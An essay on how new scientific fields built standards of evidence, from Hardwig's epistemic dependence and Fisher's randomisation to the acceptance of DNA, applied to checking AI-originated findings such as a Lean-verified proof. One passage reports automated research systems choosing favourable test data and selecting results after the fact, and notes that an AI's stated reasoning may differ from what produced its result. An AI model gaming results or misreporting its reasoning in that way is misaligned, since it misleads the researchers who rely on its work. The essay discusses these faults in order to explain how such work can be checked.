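# How new scientific fields built standards of evidence, and which of them can check AI discoveries

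## What to do with a claim no expert can check

A standard of evidence is a rule, shared across a scientific field, for what someone must show before the field accepts a claim. Most such rules assume that someone in the field can judge the work. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a theorem although no expert could judge its proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of computer code that he had produced with the AI model Claude. Nobody had read all the code, and experts could not make sense of the short sketch that came with it. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the code was the only reason to take the claim seriously. Checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann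 hypothesis*), but the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib ran the code through their programs and published a certificate the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The theorem is an AI-originated finding, meaning that its central idea, derivation or selection came from an AI system, regardless of who checked it afterwards. Computer programs settled the matter by running a source-blind check on the 17 million lines, a test whose result does not depend on who or what made the claim, or on understanding how they reached it.

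### Relying on evidence that someone else has

Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for accepting a result on grounds one cannot examine. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a great deal of knowledge works this way, inside science as well as outside it. In his formula, A has evidence for a proposition p. B has none, and may lack the training to gather it or even follow it, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig held that B's belief in p is then rational. He also held that B's reasons are odd, because they concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for p. So a chain of such appeals (B trusts C, who trusts A) has to end with someone who has the evidence.

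This point applies to experts as well as laypeople. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, on how often high-energy light produces a rare type of particle. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had called for it. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or the knower in such cases is the whole community rather than any single member.

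Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, found a problem with this position. If another person's word is never evidence, then experts who rely on the word of other experts will often have no evidence either. The simplest fix is to count testimony as evidence, as most epistemologists do. Hardwig anticipated the dispute over the word "evidence" in a footnote, where he argued that B's reasons, whatever we call them, depend logically on A's. That dependence is enough for present purposes, because it means that B has no basis for belief when there is no A.

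Jebeile (2018) describes the philosopher Wagenknecht's distinction between opaque and translucent dependence. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque when she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part or assess it in depth. It is translucent when she has enough of that expertise to examine the work but relies on the colleague anyway. Much of the dependence among the 99 physicists must have been opaque, but every part of the work had someone on the team who could assess it. The proof of November 2026 was opaque to everyone. Mathematicians had evidence about the checking programs instead, which is why Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems fair, though anyone with a large enough computer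 can run the check again.

### Four routes to trust

Somebody who cannot simply take an expert's word has four ways of finding out whether to believe a claim.

One option is to inspect the result itself, as a diner who doubts a restaurant bill can add it up again without having any opinion about the waiter. This works best when the result includes its own justification, as a sum or a proof does, and hardly at all when it is a bare assertion, such as that a certain drug is safe.

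Another option is to inspect the procedure, as a customer does when watching a butcher weigh meat. In science this means checking the methods, the raw data and the laboratory records. This helps only someone who can recognize a sound procedure, and people in a new field disagree about what one looks like.

Another option is to test the source of the claim on cases whose answers are already known, which scientists call calibration. A cook can check a new kitchen scale this way by weighing a one-kilogram bag of sugar, without knowing how the scale works. The weakness of this test is that good results on known cases may not carry over to unknown ones. A scale that is accurate at one kilogram may be badly wrong at fifty grams.

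Finally, people can test a claim's consequences, as a visitor might follow a stranger's directions to see whether the station is there. If the claim implies something observable, they can check for it, whatever they think of the claimant's method. Replication, which means repeating a study with new data or by other people to see whether the result holds, is mostly a test of this kind. A prediction can come true by luck, so the test is most informative when the predicted outcome would be surprising if the claim were false.

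People can recheck a claim's calculations or test its predictions without knowing anything about the source. To check how the source reached the claim, they have to understand its method. Testing the source on questions with known answers shows how reliable it is on those questions, but is only indirect evidence for its later claims.

Most claims that a field accepts have passed several checks, but several checks are better than one only if they do not all fail together. An independent check is one whose errors are unlikely to coincide with those of the original work or of other checks. Ten people who weigh the same parcel on the same faulty scale have in effect checked it once. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, describes a carefully built example. Lean now comes with four proof-checking programs besides its official one. Two of these are con-leche,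 written in Lean itself, and con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. A fault in Lean's compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, might lead con-leche to accept a false proof, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault. Both programs follow the same algorithm, so a mistake in the algorithm would affect both. De Moura's colleagues address that danger separately, with a mathematical proof that the algorithm is consistent. Checks can therefore be independent for one kind of error but not for another, so it helps to ask which errors they are unlikely to share.

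### Peer review without a peer

Peer review, in which a journal sends a paper to other researchers for judgement before publishing it, combines inspection of the result with inspection of the procedure. It is newer than its standing suggests, since *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973, as Mo (2026) notes in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Peer review also presupposes Hardwig's A, because an editor has to know whom to ask, and the referee has to be able to tell a good reason from a bad one. Criticism after publication needs such an expert too. Hardwig wrote that an outsider may well raise a devastating objection, but that only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is devastating.

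Hardwig saw two limits to this arrangement. Deference is not rational when nobody can find out who the experts are, and when the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend belief if possible. He treated these as occasional problems, but in a new field they are normal. Hardwig identified experts by their sustained and relevant inquiry, because often no one can yet say whose views are true. But he held that inquiry makes a person more reliable only if it is an effective way to settle the question. Centuries of inquiry have not made astrologers reliable, for example. With a new method, people still dispute whether the inquiry works. Adding referees would not help, because a referee trained in the method shares its assumptions and may miss its errors, while one from a neighboring field will tend to judge the claim by what people in that field already believe, and may reject a discovery.

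When nobody can judge an argument, people judge the person making it, asking whether she has a good record and whether she stands to gain. Hardwig observed that these questions matter more to laymen than to peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly and discover the bias. People in a field without experts are in the layman's position and have little else to go on.

### Cheap claims and costly checks

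AI findings raise these problems again, partly because there are so many of them. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a filter, because it took expertise and a good deal of time, and few people did it without being serious. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce, but it has not made them easier to check to the same degree. Ma argues that the effort needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, has to stay within what the community can spare. If AI tools halved the time needed to check a paper while the number of papers rose tenfold, the load would still be five times as heavy. The hardest part to check is validity, or whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim, because each reader has to reconstruct from the prose how the claims, evidence and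 assumptions fit together.

Ma's evidence comes largely from computer science. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began to require that survey articles in that field pass peer review elsewhere first, because AI had made them so quick to write, and an analysis reported in *Nature* found that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. This evidence shows that reviewers are under strain, but it does not measure how many false results have got through. Mathematics offers a plainer comparison between the effort of producing results and the effort of checking them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers and said its models had worked on each for an average of three hours. That is about 2,200 hours in all, not much more than one person's working year. Five weeks later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026)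 that for many of the papers nobody had yet finished the tests that would justify trusting their Lean code, although he had no reason to think the tests would fail.

Mo uses the term "verification gap" for the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it, and estimates that it could widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That range is hard to rely on because Mo extrapolates from the length of task that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can complete, rather than the number of findings they produce, and assumes that people's capacity to check stays the same.

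Ma doubts that better AI checkers alone would be enough. Paper mills and careless authors can go on using weak systems even as the best ones improve, and one improvement in generation yields many more papers, while someone must apply an improved checker to each of them. The obvious counterexample is the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines were checked in a day, but that check relied on a statement of the theorem that experts had already vetted and on a language in which a machine can test every step. Ma grants that science outside mathematics has no equivalent, and proposes a more modest "blueprint" published alongside each paper, which sets out its claims, evidence and assumptions as a linked graph so that people can examine one piece at a time. That would make checking easier wherever someone is competent to judge the pieces.

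Referees face another problem besides quantity. They can ask a human author about a step they doubt, but an AI system's answer may be worth little because, as Mo stresses, the reasoning it states may not be the reasoning that produced the result. People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking. Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists did not reject the structure for that reason. Mo uses the case to illustrate the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery, which can happen in any way, and justification, which has to stand up to scrutiny. Mo argues that scientists nonetheless accept one another's accounts for social reasons. A researcher who gives unreliable explanations loses credibility, colleagues can press her with further questions, and the community can exclude her for misconduct. An AI system has no career or reputation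 to lose. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, similarly told Quanta Magazine that authors take responsibility for their work, would be embarrassed by a mistake in it and can answer questions about it, and that a language model cannot fill all these roles.

AI companies have reputations to lose, and OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, which restores some accountability. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, which is one of the grounds on which Hardwig allowed a layman to refuse to defer to an expert.

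Mo would replace social accountability with observable workflows, in which software automatically records each prompt, output and decision while an agent works, so that others can later trace which data and experiments support which conclusion. There is some evidence that such records help. Luo and colleagues, whose study Mo reports, examined two automated research systems and found faults such as choosing favourable test data and selecting results after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and detecting them required the logs and the code. But a log of what an agent did may not reveal why it did it, and somebody has to read the log. To make the reading manageable, Mo proposes automatic checks on everything, human inspection of a sample and full review of the claims that matter most. These checks all inspect the procedure, so they still require someone who knows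 what a sound procedure looks like.

Mo also argues that science's earlier ways of establishing trust, from statistical methods to peer review, all assumed human contributors who could answer questions and face sanctions. That is true of peer review, but it may not be true of every check scientists have devised, because a check that does not involve the author works just as well when the author is a machine. To find out, we can examine how particular communities handled claims their experts could not check, in work on telepathy, new drugs, the chemistry of genes, gravitational waves, computer proofs, disease genes and protein shapes, and then examine recent AI findings in the same way. In each case, what did someone claim, and why could nobody check it? What check did people devise, which errors did it catch or miss, and how long did the field take to accept the claim?

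## Randomised experiments: from telepathy tests to the streptomycin trial

From December 1883 to April 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow took turns pressing weights on each other's fingertips at Johns Hopkins University. Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of sensation, had claimed that two weights can differ too little for anyone to feel, and they doubted it. Asking people what they felt could not settle this, because a sensation too faint to notice might still influence their judgement. Jamison (2019) points out in *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences* that Fechner's own experiments were little help, since he had served as his own subject and knew the weights in advance.

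Peirce and Jastrow describe their solution in *On Small Differences in Sensation*. A kilogram on an adapted post-office scale pressed on the subject's finger. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or started with the small weight in place, removed it and put it back. The subject, who could not see the operator, had to say which had happened, even if it felt like a guess, and rate his confidence from 0 to 3. A shuffled pack of 25 red and black cards determined the order, so the subject could not do well merely by learning the operator's habits. Someone guessing without any help from sensation would be right half the time. By the counts in the paper's notes, the two men recorded zero confidence in 3,389 trials and were right in two-thirds of them.

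This is randomisation, which means letting a physical chance process, such as shuffled cards or dice, decide which treatment comes next or who receives it. Peirce and Jastrow's version had a small flaw. Each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, so keeping count helped predict the next card, and they admit in a note that the subject fell into an unconscious habit of counting and answering accordingly. But he could keep count only by sensing the earlier changes, so counting can hardly explain the result.

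In 1884 the French physiologist Charles Richet published tests of telepathy that also used cards. One person drew a playing card at random and concentrated on it, and another guessed its suit. Richet counted 789 hits in 2,927 guesses. Guessing by chance would be right one time in four on average, so the expected number was 2,927 ÷ 4, or about 732, and Richet had 57 more. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much such totals vary by chance, is √(2,927 × ¼ × ¾), or about 23.4 hits, so Richet's total was 2.44 standard deviations above the expected number.

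*The origin of randomization*, an essay on the website of Cambridge University's Statistical Laboratory, gives the p-value as 0.015. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. People with no telepathic power would miss the expected number by at least this much, in either direction, in about 15 of every 1,000 experiments of this size. A sceptic who shuffles the cards himself can work out how often guesses should succeed by luck without knowing how telepathy is supposed to work.

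### What the small p-value left open

Richet put the odds at two to one in favour of telepathy, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Richet's 'La Suggestion Mentale'*. The p-value does not justify those odds, because its calculation assumes that telepathy does not exist. If telepathy raised the hit rate to exactly the 27% Richet observed, the hypothesis that fits his data best, his total would be about 19 times as probable as under pure guessing. A reader who had put the odds against telepathy at 1,000 to 1 should have lowered them to about 53 to 1. Edmund Gurney, himself a psychical researcher, complained that Richet had pushed the theory of probability further than was instructive.

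The result also depends on which guesses are counted. Richet's own summary, which Psi Encyclopedia quotes, gives a different total for playing cards, 510 hits in 1,833 guesses. If those guesses are part of the 2,927, the other 1,094 produced 279 hits, barely more than the 273.5 expected by chance. The statistician Diaconis (1978) wrote that a common problem in such experiments is uncertainty about which outcomes should count as evidence. One remedy he described is to run a second experiment to test any interesting but unexpected pattern from the first.

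Even a fair count of correct guesses can rule out only luck, not faint sensory cues or cheating. Peirce and Jastrow suspected that people learn much of what is passing in one another's minds from sensations too faint to notice, and suggested that this might explain some "telepathic" phenomena. Richet's guessers may have picked up such sensations from the person holding the card. Other guessers cheated. The Creery children's card guessing had impressed several scientists, but at Cambridge in 1887 observers caught two of the children signalling the suits with coughs and slight head movements, according to an account on survivalafterdeath.info.

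An experimenter can also defeat his own safeguard. Samuel Soal, a British researcher, used lists of random numbers in some of the best-known card-guessing experiments of the twentieth century. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that long sequences in his lists recurred with extra numbers inserted, and that the extra numbers tended to coincide with correct guesses. When she removed them, the scores fell to chance level, as *The ESP Experiments of Soal* recounts. Such manipulation is hard to allow for in a calculation. *Fisher's game with the devil* (Senn, 1994) quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who thought it would be very useful to take account of past information on human dishonesty, but doubted that anyone had collected it in a useful form.

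Better designs dealt with some of these problems. In a 1912 experiment, the Stanford psychologist John Coover included control trials, chosen at random, in which the sender did not look at the card. A guesser's preference for hearts would affect both kinds of trial equally, so telepathy would have to appear as a difference between them. Researchers could also repeat earlier work, as the French neurologist Georges Gilles de la Tourette did when he tried and failed to reproduce Richet's findings.

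### Did randomisation begin with telepathy?

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1988 that psychical research was a natural place for randomisation to begin. An experimenter who understands why results vary can arrange the trials so that the known causes cancel out. Nobody knew anything about the causes in telepathy, and there was good reason to suspect fraud. "The more 'empirical' and nontheoretical a question, the more randomization makes sense," Hacking wrote, in a passage that *The origin of randomization* quotes.

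The oldest known randomised trial, which Jamison describes, fits this thesis well. In 1835 a group in Nuremberg tested whether people could notice any effect of a homeopathic salt remedy. They numbered and shuffled 100 vials, then divided them into two sets of 50. All the vials contained melted snow, and one set also contained the remedy. The experimenters sealed the list of which was which and mixed the vials again. Each volunteer drank one vial and reported any symptoms two weeks later. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the trial knew who had taken the remedy, a design now called double-blind. The reports suggested no effect. Conventional doctors and homeopaths had been fighting for decades, and Jamison thinks that much of the early demand for rigorous tests came from that quarrel. Peirce and Jastrow fit the thesis less well, because they had a mathematical theory of sensation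 and suspected nobody of fraud.

Historians disagree more about how randomisation became a general rule. Hacking credited Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who advocated it from 1925, and held that Fisher knew of the psychical experiments but was not influenced by them. Trudy Dehue replied in 1997 that psychologists had gradually developed random groups before Fisher introduced them in agriculture. Hall (2007), in *R. A. Fisher and His Advocacy of Randomization*, agrees with Hacking and finds that Dehue's only evidence for earlier random groups is one education textbook from 1923. Jamison could not find a study cited in that textbook whose author had actually randomised. But he did find two educational psychology papers, published by 1927, that mention random groups in passing, as if they were nothing unusual. Fisher published his first randomised field experiment in 1927 too. Psychologists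 may well have reached the practice independently, but Fisher worked out why it was necessary and spent decades persuading researchers in other fields to adopt it.

### Eight cups of tea

Fisher gave his best-known explanation in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), in a chapter that an anthology later reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher 1956). A lady says she can tell by tasting whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Fisher proposes to prepare eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and to serve them in a random order. She knows there are four of each kind and has to pick out the four with the milk first.

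She has 8 choices for her first cup, then 7, 6 and 5, which makes 1,680 possible sequences. Each set of four cups appears in 24 orders, so there are 1,680 ÷ 24 = 70 possible sets, of which only one is right. If she were only guessing, she would pick it once in 70 experiments on average. Fisher was willing to count a perfect score as a significant result in her favour.

If she wrongly includes one tea-first cup, she must have left out one milk-first cup. She could have included any of the four tea-first cups and left out any of the four milk-first cups, so 4 × 4 = 16 sets contain exactly one mistake.

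| Milk-first cups correctly picked | Number of sets | Chance if she is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

To judge a score of three correct cups, Fisher adds the chance of getting all four to the chance of getting three, which gives 17 in 70, or 24%. He includes the higher score because a result can be rare without being evidence of skill. If guessing rarely produced three correct cups but often produced four, a score of three would not suggest skill.

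To allow for an occasional mistake, Fisher suggests enlarging the experiment. With 12 cups, six of each kind, there are 924 ways to choose six, and 37 of them contain at most one mistake. That is 4%, so the lady could make a mistake and still pass a 5% test. The experimenter could also repeat the eight-cup test. Someone guessing would get two or more perfect scores in ten attempts less than 1% of the time, as long as the experimenter counts all ten. Fisher warned that leaving out the failures would remove the basis for the calculation.

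This arithmetic assumes that only luck connects her choice with the milk. Suppose someone had put sugar in all the milk-first cups and in none of the others. She could easily sort the cups into the right two groups by sweetness, and would then have an even chance of guessing which group was which. Fisher thought it impossible to prevent such problems by making the cups identical in every other respect, because the cups will differ in thickness and the tea in strength and temperature, and nobody could list all the differences.

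Randomisation makes the list unnecessary. If a shuffle decides which four cups get the milk first, and the lady always chooses the four thinnest cups, she will get all four right once in 70 times on average. The same is true of any other preference, including ones nobody has thought of. A sceptic can therefore test her without knowing anything about taste, provided nobody tells her the answers or lets her see the cups being filled.

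### Error in the field

Fisher had first needed randomisation for experiments on potatoes and wheat. In 1919 he joined the Rothamsted agricultural station north of London, where experimenters compared fertilisers and crop varieties on neighbouring plots. Plots differ in soil and drainage, and researchers usually tried to balance these differences by laying out the treatments in a regular pattern. In a note on his paper *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher 1926), Fisher wrote that these researchers had somewhat confused the aim of making an experiment precise with that of obtaining a valid estimate of its error.

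Suppose an experimenter compares fertilisers A and B, which in fact do nothing, on four plots in a row. The soil improves from west to east, so without any treatment the plots would yield 10, 11, 12 and 13 bushels. He estimates how much yields vary by chance from the differences between plots treated alike. If he lays out the plots in the order AABB, A averages 10.5 bushels and B 12.5, while plots treated alike differ by only one bushel, so B looks better than it is. With the order ABBA, both fertilisers correctly average the same, 11.5 bushels, but the two A plots differ by three bushels. His comparison is then more accurate than he thinks, and if the fertilisers did differ, he might dismiss a real effect as chance variation.

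Fisher's solution was to arrange the plots at random, so that pairs of plots treated alike would not differ systematically from pairs treated differently. The variation between plots given the same fertiliser is then a fair guide to how much plots given different fertilisers differ by chance. Randomisation can still produce unlucky layouts, and in the four-plot example a third of the possible arrangements put both plots of one fertiliser at the richer end. But averaged over all the arrangements, the estimated error matches the real one, which no fixed pattern can guarantee.

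Fisher also showed that randomisation could replace assumptions about the data. In an experiment on 15 pairs, if the treatment had no effect, each pair's difference was just as likely to have had the opposite sign. That gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely totals, of which 863 are at least as large as the one observed. Doubling that proportion to allow for differences in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.053, close to the result of the standard test, which assumes that errors follow a bell-shaped curve.

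Many researchers were reluctant to adopt Fisher's designs. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who read the proofs of Fisher's first book, objected that random layouts were more complicated and would cause mistakes in carrying out the experiment. Others saw no need to change methods that had served for generations. Hall attributes the spread of Fisher's designs partly to researchers who came to Rothamsted to learn them and took them home to institutions around the world.

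### Why 5%?

In his 1925 textbook, Fisher suggested one chance in 20 as a convenient limit for deciding which results to take seriously. For many kinds of data this corresponds to about two standard deviations. Cowles and Davis (1982) believe his suggestion was the first specific mention of the 5% level as the test of significance. Fisher did not derive the limit from any theory, and others had used different ones. In 1885 the economist Francis Edgeworth used a threshold of about 2.8 standard deviations, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI* equates with a p-value of 0.005. Richet's result of 2.44 standard deviations would pass Fisher's test but fail Edgeworth's.

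The limit made sense for farm trials. If an experimenter wrongly reported that an innovation raised yields, others would soon try it and find out, but a useful innovation that he overlooked might be lost. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) argues on these grounds that Fisher meant 5% as a filter for results worth pursuing. His standard for accepting a fact was much stricter. His 1926 paper required that a properly designed experiment rarely fail to reach the 5% level. In the tea chapter he added that no single experiment is enough, because even a one-in-a-million coincidence will happen about as often as it should, "however surprised we may be that it should occur to *us*". Telepathy failed the requirement for reliable results because nobody could describe an experiment that would consistently show it. Later researchers often took a single p-value below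 0.05 as proof, which is especially harmful when they test many hypotheses at once.

### Streptomycin and the sealed envelope

In medicine, the main rival to randomisation was alternation, in which every second patient receives the new treatment. It was simple, and patients could see that it was fair. Many doctors also believed it was random, since patients arrive in no particular order. The Danish physician Johannes Fibiger, who tested a diphtheria serum in 1898, called for "randomly selected patients" but gave the serum to everyone admitted on alternate days. A doctor who knows which treatment comes next can influence who receives it by choosing whom to admit or by delaying an admission by a day.

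In 1933, Britain's Medical Research Council asked Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician in London, to review a draft report on a trial of serum for pneumonia. The trial plan had specified alternation, but evidence had emerged that doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control groups so as not to waste serum on them. Hill's review was so damning that the Council's secretary would not release it even to the doctors involved. Hill still defended alternation in his 1937 textbook, describing it as a form of random allocation and using the same serum trial as an example. His endorsement remained until the 1955 edition.

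By then Hill had designed the most famous randomised trial in medicine. In 1947 streptomycin was a promising but scarce treatment for tuberculosis, and the Council enrolled 107 patients with a severe form of the disease in both lungs. Fifty-five received streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone, the usual treatment for such cases. Hill used random numbers to draw up separate lists for men and women at each hospital, and put each assignment in a numbered, sealed envelope. Staff opened the envelope only after the patient had been accepted, so a doctor could not turn someone away because of the treatment they had been assigned.

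The control patients received no dummy injections, so the doctors treating them knew who was getting the drug, but the specialists who assessed the chest X-rays did not. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (7%) had died, compared with 14 of the 52 in the control group (27%).

Fisher's tea-tasting argument applies to these deaths. If streptomycin made no difference to survival, the same 18 people would have died whichever group they were assigned to. Ignoring the separate lists for each hospital and sex, only about 6 in 1,000 random divisions of the patients would put four or fewer of those deaths in the streptomycin group. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the drug acts on bacteria. However, it covers only the first six months, and many of the treated patients developed resistant bacteria, so much of the early benefit was later lost.

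Hill had little interest in this argument. His colleague Richard Doll said that Hill randomised to eliminate bias in allocation and not for "any esoteric statistical reason", and Hill wrote in 1988 that Fisher may have influenced him, "but not very much". In the 1955 edition of his textbook, Hill wrote that random allocation kept doctors' preferences from affecting who went into each group, stopped doctors from overcompensating for biases they suspected in themselves, and prevented critics from accusing them of rigging the comparison. These are good reasons, and Hill could explain them to doctors without using mathematics. But they suggest that alternation is acceptable as long as everyone is honest, which Fisher would have denied.

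That may be one reason alternation lasted so long. In trials of care around childbirth across 57 countries, alternation and similar methods remained the most common approach until the early 1960s. They still accounted for nearly a quarter of these trials in the late 1970s, thirty years after the streptomycin report. Even the 1950s trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which involved more than a million American children, was only partly randomised. Jamison writes that some health departments preferred to vaccinate all second-graders and compare them with the classes above and below.

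### A drug from an AI system

Researchers now also use randomised trials to test drugs that come from AI systems. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and then to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the protein. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early test mainly of safety, in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

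The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo. The gap is encouraging, because the disease normally makes lung capacity decline. But the groups were small and their results varied widely. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6 or 7 times in 100. That misses Fisher's 5% level, even before allowing for the three doses tested. On this evidence rentosertib is promising but unproven, and the researchers called for larger and longer trials.

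The trial was a source-blind check, so it did not matter how the AI system had arrived at TNIK or at the molecule. For the same reason, a successful larger trial would not show that the system was right about why the drug works. Researchers would have to test the mechanism separately.

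## Molecular biology: how DNA was accepted as the genetic material

A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing which ingredient is responsible. In the early 1940s Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, medical researchers at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, were trying to find out which ingredient in an extract of dead bacteria permanently changed living ones. In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* (1944) they concluded that it was deoxyribonucleic acid, or DNA. If they were right, genes were probably made of DNA, which hardly anyone expected.

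The work grew out of an odd result with pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia. They come in several types, each with its own kind of sugary capsule that protects it from the host's immune system. Some strains have lost the capsule and are harmless. In 1928 the British bacteriologist Frederick Griffith injected mice with a harmless strain descended from Type II, together with Type III bacteria killed by heat. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained living Type III bacteria, whose descendants also had Type III capsules. Researchers at the Rockefeller Institute later produced the same change in test tubes, and then with an extract filtered to remove all the cells.

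Using two types ruled out the possibility that the bacteria had regained their capsules without help. A strain that has lost its capsule sometimes does this, but it always regains the capsule of its own type. A Type II strain that grows a Type III capsule must therefore have got something from the extract.

### Identifying the active substance

Avery and colleagues grew Type III bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres and killed them by heating to 65°C, which also disabled an enzyme in the cells that would have destroyed the active substance. They extracted the cells' contents with a bile salt, removed protein with chloroform and digested the remains of the capsules with an enzyme. Then they added alcohol drop by drop. When there was about as much alcohol as extract, fibres separated out and wound around the stirring rod. A 75-litre batch yielded between 10 and 25 milligrams of these fibres,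 and three billionths of a gram was enough to transform bacteria in a test tube.

Chemical analysis suggested that the fibres were nearly pure DNA. A standard colour test for DNA was strongly positive, and two tests for protein were negative. DNA should contain 1.69 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus by weight, and the team measured ratios between 1.58 and 1.75 in four samples, with an average of 1.67. Protein contains plenty of nitrogen and almost no phosphorus, so protein contamination would have raised the ratio, but only slightly. If 5% of a sample were protein with the usual 16% nitrogen, the ratio would be about 1.79. With 2% protein it would be 1.73, which is within the range the team measured.

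Next they tried to destroy the active substance with enzymes, each of which breaks down a particular kind of molecule. Trypsin and chymotrypsin, which digest protein, did not affect the extract's ability to transform bacteria. Neither did ribonuclease, which digests RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. The team had no pure enzyme that digests DNA, so they used crude preparations from dog intestines, rabbit bone, pig kidneys, animal blood and pneumococci, all of which contain many enzymes. They also tested each preparation on known samples of DNA. Only the preparations that broke down DNA stopped the extract from transforming bacteria.

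The team used heat to test whether the same enzyme both broke down DNA and inactivated the extract. After half an hour at 60°C, dog serum could no longer do either. Rabbit serum could still do both at 60°C but lost both abilities at 65°C. An unrelated enzyme survived 60°C in dog serum but not in rabbit serum, so the heat was not simply disabling everything in the dog serum. Physical tests agreed with the chemical ones. When the team spun the purified material in an ultracentrifuge, which separates molecules by how fast they settle, the transforming activity moved at the same speed as the DNA.

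### A trace of protein

These tests relied on different properties of DNA, so they were unlikely all to be wrong about the bulk of the material, but none could rule out a small amount of something else. Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at the same institute who had supplied some of the DNA for the enzyme tests, thought a protein contaminant might be transforming the bacteria. As Stegenga (2011) explains in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, the available tests could miss up to 5% protein, and trypsin might have failed to digest a protein covered by DNA. Even if the fibres had been 99.99% DNA, a rough calculation suggests that the smallest dose that worked would have contained more than three million protein molecules of ordinary size. Avery's team had themselves raised the possibility of an active contaminant in the 1944 paper.

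McCarty and Avery replied in 1946 by showing that a purified enzyme that digests DNA destroyed the transforming activity. This made it hard to doubt that DNA was necessary, but it didn't rule out Mirsky's suspicion that the active substance was a nucleoprotein, a compound of DNA and protein, because digesting the DNA would destroy that too. Only better purification could show that protein was unnecessary. Earlier tests could have missed as much as 5% protein. By 1949 Rollin Hotchkiss, a colleague of Avery's, had purified the DNA until, by his estimate, it contained at most 0.02% protein, and it still transformed bacteria.

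No purification removes every trace of protein from DNA, so at some point the burden of proof has to shift. When Mirsky repeated his doubts at a 1947 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island, the French microbiologist André Boivin answered that anyone who believed in an active protein now had to demonstrate it, which nobody ever did. Boivin's own evidence was weaker than this argument, because other laboratories could not repeat his reported transformation of the gut bacterium *E. coli* with DNA.

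Geneticists had different reasons for doubt. Proteins seemed much better suited to being the genetic material, because they are chains of about 20 kinds of building block that can be arranged in countless ways. DNA has only four, which differ in their bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). Phoebus Levene, another Rockefeller chemist, had proposed that these four repeat in a fixed order, which would leave DNA unable to store information. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, called DNA "so stupid a substance", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*.

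It was also unclear whether transformation had anything to do with genes. Geneticists found genes by crossing organisms and following traits through the offspring, but before 1946 nobody had shown that bacteria could be crossed. In 1942 the biologist Julian Huxley left bacteria out of his account of evolution because "they have no genes". Even someone who believed bacteria had genes could agree with the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had suggested in 1941 that the extract contained no hereditary material and merely caused a specific mutation. So biochemists could say what was in the extract but not whether it was a gene, and geneticists could not apply their usual test or easily judge the purification. No single field had all the evidence in 1944, so Hardwig's chain of trust could not end with experts who did.

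### The blender experiment

In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, Hershey and Chase (1952) avoided the purification problem by using bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Phages consist of little more than protein and DNA. A phage attaches to a bacterium, which soon bursts and releases many new phages, so whatever enters the cell should include the phage's genes.

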